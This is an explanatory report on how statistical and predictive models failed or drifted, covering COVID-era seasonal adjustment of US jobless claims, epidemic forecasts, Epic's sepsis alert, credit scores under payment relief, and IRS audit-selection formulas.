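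The error was largest in spring. The factors scale raw claims upwards at that time of year, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Getting an Accurate Picture of New Unemployment Claims*. Fox Business' *Data quirk inflates coronavirus jobless figures by 3.7M* reports that the adjustment added 850,000 claims in a single week of March. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calculated that it raised the total for the five weeks to mid-April from 24 million to 26 million. In July the adjustment turned a fall in claims into a rise. According to Axios (2020), many news outlets reported the first increase in 15 weeks, although the raw number had fallen from 1.5 million to 1.4 million.

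Economists outside the government noticed the problem within about a month, because the department publishes the raw counts alongside the adjusted ones. *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (Monsell, 2021) cites a blog post of 24 April 2020 in which the economists Heerdt and Wright advised their colleagues to look at the raw data. Monsell explains that the repair took longer because the bureau's program for weekly claims could not produce additive factors, so he had to revise it first. BLS delivered the new factors in August, and the department first used them on 3 September, more than five months after the surge began. BLS had switched its monthly employment survey to additive factors as soon as abnormal figures came in.

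The correction produced a misleading drop in the published figure, from 1.011 million to 881,000 in the week of the change. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* showed that the drop came from the new method, because the department had applied additive factors only to the latest week and left earlier weeks unchanged. Raw claims had risen, and so had the adjusted figure when Haver used the same method for every week.

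### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected predictions from research groups, companies and government agencies, and each week combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the hub in April 2020. The CDC began publishing the ensemble's forecasts of new cases in August 2020. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models.

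Each team submitted a range of likely values as well as a central estimate. A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual count 95% of the time, and the share of intervals that do so is called coverage. Coverage alone is easy to game, because an interval from zero to the whole population is always right. Forecasters therefore also score each interval by its width:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the actual count falls outside

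Here α is the probability of an outcome outside the interval. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so an outcome outside the interval adds 40 times its distance from the interval to the score. Lower scores are better. The *weighted interval score* combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the central estimate.

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, applied these measures to 9.7 million case forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Their baseline forecast repeated the latest weekly count, much like the recency rule that outperformed Google Flu Trends, with a range based on past changes in the counts. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 of 22 for the country as a whole. The ensemble was among the few that beat it at both levels. According to the abstract, most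 forecasts beat the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Most forecasts were also overconfident. Some teams' 95% intervals contained the eventual count only 23% of the time, and no team's 50% intervals contained it more than 36% of the time. Forecasts did worst when cases were changing fastest. Teams generally predicted too few cases while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking, and forecasts of a further rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak. The baseline always predicted no change, yet it outscored most teams during rises and falls because its intervals were wider.

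European forecasters had similar trouble. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* set its evaluation rules in advance and followed 13 teams through the autumn wave of 2020. It also found overconfident forecasts, and the models beat a simple baseline for case numbers only over short periods. Human judgement did not solve the problem. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, both the people and the models overshot the peak of July 2021, and every approach's 90% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than 70% of the time.

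Teams could revise their models every week, so old training data cannot fully explain the errors. Even a model just fitted to the current growth rate will be wrong when a new variant or a change in behaviour alters that rate. Only 3 of the 26 models in the American evaluation assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts of deaths were generally better than forecasts of cases. Lopez and colleagues suggest that this is because reported cases give advance notice of deaths, while no routine health statistic gives comparable notice of cases.

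The best individual forecast came from a team that combined three machine learning models and chose their weights by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so nobody knows whether its forecasts would have stayed accurate during them.

The CDC and its partners checked each forecast against actual counts within one to four weeks. In November 2020 they could see that fewer than half of the ensemble's 95% intervals for states contained the actual count, even one week ahead. That share dropped sharply again during later surges, and the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, about a year after the first clear warning. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, actual cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every forecast length.

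The withdrawal was reasonable because nobody knew how to repair the fault. The difficulty outlasted the emergency. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found it in a similar American project on flu. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered 78% to 90% of results, depending on the season and how far ahead it forecast, and accuracy again fell when hospital admissions were changing quickly.

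### Why sudden breaks are easier to see

EDF's model normally missed demand by about 1.4%, so an error of about 5%, mostly in the same direction across 48 forecasts a day, was obvious without a statistical test. If demand had instead drifted 5% below an unchanging forecast over five years, as households bought more efficient appliances, the error would have grown by less than 0.1 percentage points a month. A forecaster could have attributed any single month's increase to mild weather or a weak economy.

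A model's decline is easier to detect when outcomes arrive soon after its predictions, because errors accumulate quickly. If the model still works as well as before, its errors should be about as large as they used to be and fall on both sides of zero. A week of large errors in the same direction is strong evidence that the model has got worse, and EDF had such a week by 23 March 2020. An employment service that predicts long-term unemployment would have needed another year to collect the same evidence.

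A sudden shift also tends to have a known date and cause. The researchers knew when France's lockdown began, so they did not have to work out whether the forecast errors were due to chance, and they could enter the date into the Kalman filter.

Outcome data that arrive quickly also have to be accurate. COVID-19 case counts were less reliable than meter readings because testing, the use of home tests and reporting rules changed during the pandemic. But when Lopez and colleagues left out the weeks with revised or unusual counts, their main results stayed the same.

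### Retraining on an abnormal year

If an agency retrains a model on data from an emergency, the model may learn the emergency's patterns as normal and apply them to later years.

Economists had seen this happen after the recession of 2008–09. Wright (2013) showed in *Unseasonal Seasonals?* that the seasonal adjustment of American payroll figures had treated part of the crash as a regular seasonal dip. In later years, the adjustment corrected for a dip that did not occur. At first, this raised reported employment by slightly more than 100,000 in the first half of the year and lowered it by a similar amount in the second half. Wright was also one of the two economists who warned about unemployment claims in April 2020.

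The pandemic could have distorted seasonal adjustment far more than it did. According to Liberty Street Economics (2021), the events of 2020 would have completely dominated the estimated seasonal pattern without special treatment. As a simplified example, suppose that one week of March normally has 0.9 times the claims of an average week, but had 5 times as many in 2020. Averaged over five years, that week's seasonal factor would be (4 × 0.9 + 5) ÷ 5 = 1.72. If 224,000 people then filed in that week of a normal year, dividing by 1.72 would give an adjusted figure of about 130,000 instead of the correct 249,000 or so, and the earlier surge would make current layoffs look low.

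Statisticians prevent this by marking abnormal observations as outliers, which keeps them out of the estimate of the seasonal pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the choice of outliers as partly a matter of judgement. Marking too few lets the emergency distort the seasonal factors, while marking too many excludes the recent data the model needs to reflect lasting changes in habits. In its monthly employment survey, BLS at first marked any new figure more than 2 standard errors from the model's prediction. Early in 2021, as the economy reopened, it raised the limit to 3.32 to avoid excluding too much.

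Some distortion remained in the weekly claims figures. Once the worst effects had passed, BLS returned to multiplicative factors, and in early 2023 the adjusted figures made layoffs look very low. The Department of Labor's *Revision to Seasonal Adjustment Factors* (2023) announced that BLS had changed its set of outliers now that the pandemic's effects were clearer. The revision raised the figure for the week ending 25 March 2023 from 198,000 to 246,000. Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed* (2023) attributes the error to the pandemic's effect on the seasonal calculation.

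The raw count for that week was about 224,000, so the old factor must have been about 1.13 and the new one 0.91. The old factor implied that claims are unusually high in late March, although they are normally below average in spring. The mass layoffs of 2020 had also begun in late March.

This second error was harder to notice than the first because it was much smaller and had no obvious starting date. Nobody could check the adjusted figure against a count either, since the seasonal part of unemployment claims is always an estimate. Kitco (2023) reports that the revised series showed claims rising from mid-February, in line with other signs of a weakening job market. Before the revision, economists polled by Reuters had expected 200,000 claims for the following week, close to the faulty series. The department reported 228,000. One economist thought the new seasonal factors might exaggerate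 the rise but captured its direction better than the old ones.

A cruder comparison, which used no seasonal model, correctly suggested that an adjusted figure below 200,000 was too low. Raw claims in the week ending 25 March were 14% higher than in the same week a year earlier. More than a third of the increase came from Massachusetts, so this was weak evidence about the whole country.

BLS has since made the adjustments for March 2020 to June 2021 final. In March 2024, it also switched to a different type of model for weekly claims, partly because the new type is easier to maintain.

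## Risk scores that broke during COVID-19

The pandemic also disrupted two American risk scores for individuals in spring 2020. A hospital alarm for sepsis sounded so often that nurses complained, while consumer credit scores rose during mass unemployment with no sign of a problem in the credit files.

### How the sepsis alarm works

Epic Systems sells software for electronic patient records and had 42% of the American acute-care hospital market in 2024, according to TechTarget. The software includes a model that warns staff about sepsis, a leading cause of death among hospital patients. Epic built the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a patient and converts the total into a probability. *External validation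 of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among the model's inputs.

The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital sent staff an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. With a threshold that low, most alerts will be false even if the model is well calibrated, and a small rise in many patients' scores can trigger many new alerts.

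Some of the inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. The first version counted antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis, but a doctor may order antibiotics because they already think a patient has an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adult patients. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then their doctors no longer needed a warning.

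Epic's sepsis model was already weak before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false alarms, which is true, but AUC does not depend on the threshold.

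### More alerts for fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts before and after COVID-19 reached hospitals in four health systems. The study aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

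| Start of week, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were no longer there. But even if none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the percentage only to 14% (953 out of 6,634). The patients in hospital after the outbreak must also have set off alerts more often than the patients there before.

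One reason is that patients were sicker. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave of COVID-19 went on to intensive care or died, so many of the new alerts may have been justified. The other possible reason is a relationship shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 50 patients with a fever, of whom 10 develop bacterial sepsis. It then admits another 50 with a fever caused by COVID-19, of whom 2 develop it. The risk for a patient with a fever has fallen from 20% to 12%, but a model fitted to older records will still weight fever as if the risk were 20%.

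Nobody has established how much each reason contributed. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious but give no figures, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They add that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The committee responsible for the hospital's AI systems made the decision after nurses reported that the volume of alerts felt untenable. Its chair, Karandeep Singh, was an author of both papers. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily number of alerts did not rise in the first two weeks. The share of patients with an alert had started to rise a week earlier, so a hospital that tracked the percentage would have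 had slightly more notice.

The nurses were reacting to their workload, which does not show whether alerts are correct. If the new disease had lowered patients' scores, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions and no reason to complain, even though a missed case of sepsis is more dangerous than a false alarm.

### The sepsis model since 2020

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the hospital later turned it back on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan and three other health systems used the first version for live alerts until they installed the second. Michigan's figures for the second version begin in November 2024.

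Other hospitals adopted the first version after its problems had become public. Harris Health, which runs two county hospitals in Houston, switched it on in December 2022, a month after Epic had released the replacement. Ostermayer and colleagues found that during 2023 the alarm gave a timely warning in 550 of 3,730 sepsis cases (14.7%), counting only cases within six hours of an alert. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The researchers think the poor performance was partly because Harris Health's patients, who are mostly Hispanic or Black, probably differed from those in Epic's original data, a mismatch that would have existed from the first day rather than developing through drift.

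The second version uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a single national threshold would suit few of them. False alarms remained common, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours.

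In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

A locally trained model can still drift. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, looked for drift at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts. They trained the second version on patients from early 2023 and ran it between March and August 2024 without showing staff its scores. They calculated its AUC for each week and found no drift. The result is reassuring for those months, which contained no shock like that of 2020, but the check was part of a research study done before the group decided whether to use the model.

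Routine monitoring still seems patchy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that in 2021 no formal system tracked the tool's safety or performance across hospitals, and that the tool had not needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Wong, Currey and colleagues write in 2026 that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A review of independent tests of Epic's prediction tools, also from 2026 and reported by TechTarget, found 22 studies covering 34 sites, which is few for software used at hundreds of hospitals.

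Monitoring is also difficult because alerts can change the records used to check them. Researchers usually identify sepsis in hospital records partly by whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for bacteria). If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing the rate of recorded sepsis before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant change. They say there is no standard solution to drift caused by changes in doctors' behaviour.

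### Credit scores that rose with unemployment

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. In the United States, lenders report each customer's payments to credit bureaus, which sell scores based on these records. The Equifax Risk Score, from one of the largest bureaus, predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. A higher score means a lower risk. The main inputs are payment history, the amount owed and credit card utilisation, the share of the card limit that a borrower is using.

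Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. Job losses normally lead to missed payments, which lower credit scores. But Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the average household score, which had been steady at about 712, rose by seven points between March and September. After the 2008 financial crisis, scores took three years to rise by the same proportion.

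Part of the explanation is the CARES Act, the relief law that Congress passed in March 2020. People with federally backed mortgages could ask for forbearance, which let them stop paying for a time without penalty. The government automatically paused payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. Lenders can ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due, but *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that the act required lenders to report loans under such arrangements as "current", as they do for a borrower who is paying on time.

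Cherry, Jiang and colleagues estimate in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief* (2021) that more than 70 million people with loans worth $2.3 trillion entered forbearance between March 2020 and May 2021 and skipped $86 billion in payments. People with lower incomes and lower credit scores were more likely to do so. According to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021), about 8% of borrowers who entered mortgage forbearance were already behind on their payments, and lenders then reported most of them as current too.

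Borrowers who had stopped paying could see their scores improve. Surane reports in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn’t as reliable POST-COVID* that scores rose by an average of 14 points for homeowners in forbearance and 7 points for other homeowners. By the third quarter of 2021, low-income people with student loans had gained 48 points, according to Fortune's *Freezing student loan payments helped boost credit scores* (2022).

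Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers whose loans are all listed as current, and 2% of them normally default within two years. During the relief period, the lender again has 1,000 customers listed as current, but 100 of them have stopped paying and have a 15% chance of defaulting once relief ends. The lender should now expect 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.15 = 33 defaults instead of 20. This is a relationship shift because the same entry in the file now goes with a higher risk, but it can occur without any change in how a given borrower behaves.

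A lender that compared its scores with recorded outcomes would not have found the problem either. The score predicts late payment, and while relief lasted, lenders did not record skipped payments as late. Default rates would have been lower than the scores predicted, suggesting that the model overestimated risk.

Economists noticed the discrepancy using information from outside the credit files. Cherry and colleagues used local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles to estimate how many borrowers should have fallen behind, then compared this with the number on record. They called the difference "missing defaults". Delinquency had fallen from 3% to 1.8%, although the historical link between unemployment and mortgage default suggested it would rise substantially.

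### Payment relief or lower card balances

Economists within the US Federal Reserve disagree about how much of the rise in scores came from payment relief. Goodman and colleagues, at its Board of Governors, think relief was the largest cause. Scores rose most among the lowest-scoring borrowers, and their delinquency fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law required forbearance.

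Kowalik, Liu and Wang, two of them from the Boston Fed, give more weight to lower credit card balances. With shops closed and the government sending out cheques, many households reduced their card balances. A 10-percentage-point fall in card utilisation was associated with a rise of about 9 points in the score. They estimate that lower utilisation accounts for about 30% of the increase among the tenth of households with the lowest scores, and for 40–45% among the rest. They argue that too few households used forbearance for it to have raised the average score much.

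However, their comparison of different kinds of credit leaves out student loans, where borrowers received relief automatically. Their estimates also leave more than half of the increase unexplained. Payment relief therefore seems more likely to have been a major cause than they conclude, especially for borrowers with low scores.

The disagreement matters less for a lender assessing an individual. Both groups accept that forbearance protected the scores of people who had stopped paying, and Kowalik and colleagues found that those scores moved much like the scores of people who kept paying. Lower card balances could also mislead lenders, since they partly reflected temporary government support.

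### How lenders and central banks responded

American lenders did not fully trust the higher scores. Early in the pandemic, they became much less likely to approve new credit for applicants with low scores, and banks reported tightening their standards. Borrowing stayed roughly flat in the groups whose scores had risen most. Goodman and colleagues infer that lenders did not offer these people much more credit, though they note that fewer people were applying. In May 2021, more than a year after the relief law had changed the records, a New York Fed analyst warned publicly that scores "may be less informative" than usual, as *The almighty credit score isn't as reliable post-Covid, Fed says* reports.

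In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 British banks that held about 88% of the sector's assets (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). About 35% said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The report suggests that large movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance probably caused this, and that banks also had to recalibrate traditional models.

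The 35% figure is a share of banks, about nine of them, and does not measure how inaccurate any model became. The question also covered every use of machine learning, including fraud detection and customer service, not just credit scores. Banks could report only the problems they had noticed, and the American credit records suggest that some would have been hard to notice. In a follow-up article, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), the Bank of England called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests. Bholat and colleagues had pointed out that such monitoring is harder for a bank that buys a model from a supplier, because the knowledge of how it works stays outside the bank.

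The British government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan to small firms, and banks approved the loans without checking whether applicants were creditworthy. Firms made more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Some banks later used machine learning to look for the riskier loans among those they had made.

The warnings before American relief ended were clearer than the evidence of what happened afterwards. A study summarised in Federal Financial Analytics' *The Meaning of Mortgage Forbearance* (2021) projected that the rate of serious delinquency would rise from 0.9% to 3.8%, and concluded that credit scores were no guide to the risk of people still in forbearance. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that late payments on credit cards began to rise at the end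 of 2021, after two years of rising scores. This is what one would expect if lenders had given cards to people whose scores were too high. But Experian's *Credit risk impact of COVID-19 payment relief* names higher prices and rising interest rates among the new pressures on household finances, so the timing alone cannot show how many of the late payments resulted from misleading scores.

### When a rule changes what a record means

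At the hospitals, patients arrived with a new disease, and the people who received the alerts could notice the difference within weeks. The change in credit records came from a law that immediately made the figures look better. Borrowers had no reason to complain about higher scores, and lenders saw fewer late payments. The people best placed to notice were economists who knew that unemployment had risen and expected defaults to follow.

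Hospital records can change meaning in the same way. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that uses tests for lactate, a substance in the blood. Doctors mostly order the test when they suspect sepsis, so an order is a sign of risk. If a hospital then adopts a policy of testing more patients, an order becomes a weaker sign, and the model will overestimate the risk for patients tested without any suspicion of sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues describe how hospitals recorded more diagnoses of sepsis after payment rules made that diagnosis more profitable than others. For a model trained to predict recorded sepsis, the new outcome data would then partly reflect the payment rules.

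Statistical monitoring may detect a jump in lactate tests or diagnoses, but it cannot show whether patients have changed or only their records. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that the committee in charge of a hospital's models ask clinical and administrative departments about major coding changes before they happen. The same approach would have worked for credit scores. The CARES Act set out the new reporting rule, so anyone who knew which inputs a score used could have predicted the problem in March 2020, before borrowers missed any payments.

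## Tax audit selection in the United States

The pandemic disrupted forecasts and risk scores within weeks, but the formulas used to choose American taxpayers for audit went out of date gradually over many years, and nobody can say exactly when they went wrong. To keep the formulas current, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has to audit some people at random. These audits are expensive and unpopular, and the IRS did not carry out a new round for more than a decade.

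### How the IRS scores a return

In the 1960s, IRS auditors read returns and used their own judgement to choose which to audit. *IRS’ Return Selection Process* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the system that replaced this method in 1969. A computer scores every individual return with a set of formulas called the discriminant function, or DIF. A higher score means a higher probability that an audit would change the tax. Returns above a national cutoff go into a pool, and local offices request as many as they need, starting with the highest scores. An experienced auditor then reads each return and either accepts it or marks the items to examine.

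Discriminant analysis is an old statistical method for telling two groups apart. Developers take returns that auditors have already checked, divide them into those with errors and those without, and look for the weights that best separate the two. In its simplest form,

score = w₁ × (first item on the return) + w₂ × (second item) + …

If large charitable deductions often turned out to be wrong in the checked returns, such deductions will raise a new return's score.

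The checked returns have to include every type of taxpayer. Ordinary audits don't provide this range, because the IRS mostly audits returns that already look suspicious. It therefore used to audit a random sample of returns every three years, checking each one line by line even where nothing seemed wrong.

The formulas appear to have helped a great deal at first. The IRS judges how well it selects returns by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. GAO's *New Compliance Research Effort Is on Track, but Important Work Remains* (2002) gives a rate of 46% for the year before the IRS began using the formulas and about 19% for returns filed in 1994.

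### Fourteen years on data from 1988

The IRS last ran a survey of the old type on about 50,000 returns for 1988, and began using the results to score returns in January 1993. Bennett writes in the IRS paper *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program’s Reporting Compliance Study* that on the usual timetable the agency would probably also have surveyed returns for 1991, 1994, 1997 and 2000. It tried three times during the 1990s to run another survey, but could not get support from Congress and other groups.

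The most ambitious survey would have covered more than 150,000 returns for 1994, including 92,000 from individuals. People who had done nothing wrong would have had to produce records for every line of their returns. Congress, the media and taxpayers objected, and the IRS cancelled the survey before the first audit, partly because of its cost. In 1996, GAO urged the IRS to find another way to get reliable data.

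The replacement, the National Research Program, began with about 47,000 returns for 2001. To reduce the burden on taxpayers, examiners first compared each return with information from employers, banks and public records, then asked only about items they could not confirm. The IRS planned line-by-line audits for only 1,683 returns, to check the shorter method.

Old data made even this survey hard to plan. In 2002 the IRS expected to accept about 8,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer and to settle another 9,000 by letter. According to Bennett's final count, it accepted 2,937 and chose 1,817 for audit by letter, while 41,067 needed a meeting. GAO's *IRS Is Implementing the National Research Program as Planned* (2003) attributes the difference partly to the 1988 data behind the estimates and partly to new instructions for examiners. Bennett adds that the final sample contained more complex,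 high-income returns.

In 2005, the IRS was still using 1988 data to score returns for 2004. It began using new formulas based on the survey in January 2006.

### Whether the old formulas got worse

The IRS's no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed, rose from about 19% for returns filed in 1994 to 24% for 1998 returns, and the agency projected 27% for returns filed in 2005. According to the tax publisher CCH, IRS Commissioner Charles Rossotti showed reporters a chart on which the rate climbed from under 20% in 1987 to more than 25% in 2002. He blamed the lack of up-to-date data. GAO agreed in 2003 that because of the old data, a "large and growing number" of audits fell on people who had paid correctly.

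The decline is documented, but its size depends heavily on which audits one counts. GAO's 1999 report looked only at audits in which an examiner met the taxpayer and went through the books. Among returns received in 1994 that the formulas had selected, it found a no-change rate of 25%, not 19%. This six-point gap for the same year is larger than the whole increase that the IRS reported up to 1998. The IRS's published rates for individual audits closed in 1992–94 were lower still, at 8% to 15%, because they included cases such as people who had filed no return, where an audit nearly always changes something.

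Formulas based on newer data also made no dramatic difference in their first two years, which suggests that old data was not the main problem. The IRS switched to formulas based on the 1988 survey at the start of 1993. According to GAO, the no-change rate for formula-selected returns was 27% in 1992, 27% in 1993 and 25% in 1994. The comparison is imperfect because the IRS audited more than twice as many of these returns in 1994 as in 1993, and so presumably had to include lower-scoring returns.

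The surveys also do not clearly show that taxpayers had become less honest. The share of tax that people reported correctly fell from 93.2% for 1988 to 92.4% for 2001, which Bennett called a real but modest deterioration. However, the share had been even lower in 1979, at 91.6%, and the 1988 and 2001 surveys used different methods. When the IRS audited a small sample using the old method, the result differed from the new method's by slightly more than two percentage points, well over twice the apparent decline. Bennett suspected a fault in the small sample and treated the methods as equivalent for the time being.

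The evidence that the kinds of error had changed is stronger. In the 1988 survey, auditors most often had to correct interest income, on an estimated 15.5 million returns, followed by cash gifts to charity, on 11.1 million. In the 2001 survey, gifts came first, on 17.0 million returns, and interest had fallen to 13.6 million. A formula fitted to the earlier pattern could easily have given too much weight to interest and too little to gifts.

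A direct test would have been to score the 2001 sample with both the old and the new formulas and compare how well each picked out incorrect returns. Bennett reports no such comparison. Rossotti promised that updated formulas would spare at least 15,000 taxpayers an audit, but that was a forecast. Outdated data are a plausible cause of the rising no-change rate, and changes in society are a plausible reason why the data no longer fitted. But changes in tax law, in the mix of cases or in the quality of the audits could also have contributed, and nobody has separated these effects.

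### Smaller random samples, partly chosen by AI

The IRS has continued random audits since 2001, but on far fewer returns. GAO's *IRS Should Take Steps to Ensure Continued Improvement in Estimates* (2024) gives the approximate numbers. From 2006 the IRS combined three years of audits for each estimate, which let it sample fewer returns each year without losing precision. In 2016 it cut the sample because its resources were shrinking.

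| Tax year | Returns in the sample | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | At random within groups of similar returns |
| 2016 | 3,400 | At random within groups |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | At random within groups |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 at random within groups; 1,500 and 2,500 with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 and 2,500 with AI |

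The AI models first estimate how likely each return is to be wrong and how much tax an audit would add. For the sample of 1,500, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about errors that are new or that recent random audits have not found. It then draws at random from each group, so every return has some chance of being selected. For the sample of 2,500, it picks remaining returns that are more likely to have a large change in tax.

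The smaller sample is a sensible response to drift, because it directs scarce audits to the returns for which the models' predictions are least certain. The larger one could bring in more money and more information about high earners, but it depends on the models being right. If they wrongly rate a new type of evasion as low-risk, the 2,500 audits will probably miss it, and only the other 1,500 can reveal it.

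Random audits now include very few returns from some groups. They used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers. The new design has included fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for this group. To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to combine random audits with ordinary ones. This would add many more cases, but ordinary audits are not chosen at random, so their results may not represent the whole group.

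Results also arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate of unpaid tax for 2014–2016 in October 2022. A year later it estimated the 2021 amount at $688 billion, generally assuming that people had complied at the same rates as in 2014–2016. The pandemic began between those periods, and if it changed how honestly or accurately people reported their income, the projection would not reflect it.

Even a random audit can miss unreported tax. Examiners differ in how much they find, so the IRS estimates what its best examiner would have found and raises the total to match. For 2014–2016, this increased the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a trial on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems from those the usual examiners found. If no examiner recognises a type of evasion,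 it will be missing from the data however the IRS draws its sample.

GAO found that the IRS had no written schedule for updating the AI models or their inputs, and no plan for judging whether the new sampling method worked. The IRS had nevertheless stopped using the traditional method after tax year 2019, before getting the full results of that year's side-by-side comparison. Officials replied that the project was still a pilot, that early results were as intended and that they could still go back to the old method. The IRS agreed to GAO's recommendations, including one to complete the documentation.

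### Risk scores from 2001

A different system selects most audits of refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax a person owes. The main one, the EITC, accounted for 78% of these audits planned for 2023. The IRS conducts the audits by letter and usually holds back the credit until the audit ends.

GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) describes the system, called the Dependent Database. It applies a list of rules to each return, including one that checks whether two people have claimed the same child. It also compares the return with two outside sources, a register of child support and custody cases and a Social Security file that links children to their parents. A second model then scores the returns that break a rule, and the IRS audits the highest-scoring returns first until it has filled its planned workload.

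Some of the risk scores in the Dependent Database differ by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since the system began in 2001. The second model dated from 2009 and remained in use until 2024. It contained 44 rules that predicted an error, each with its own level of confidence, and calculated the final score from the sum of those levels and the number of rules a return triggered. GAO noticed that a return could trigger all the same rules as another, plus some extra ones, and still get a lower score. The model would have had this design fault from the start. If the score were an average, for instance, a return that triggered one rule with a confidence of 90% would score 90, while a return that triggered the same rule and another at 50% would score only 70.

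The outside data also had weaknesses. The custody register depends on parents to report changes, so it may show a child at an old address. In 2011 the IRS found the register too unreliable to justify correcting a return without an audit, but kept using it to choose whom to audit because it still considered the register a strong indicator of risk. The Social Security file generally covers only children born after 1998, and it records parents but not grandparents or other relatives who may be entitled to claim a child.

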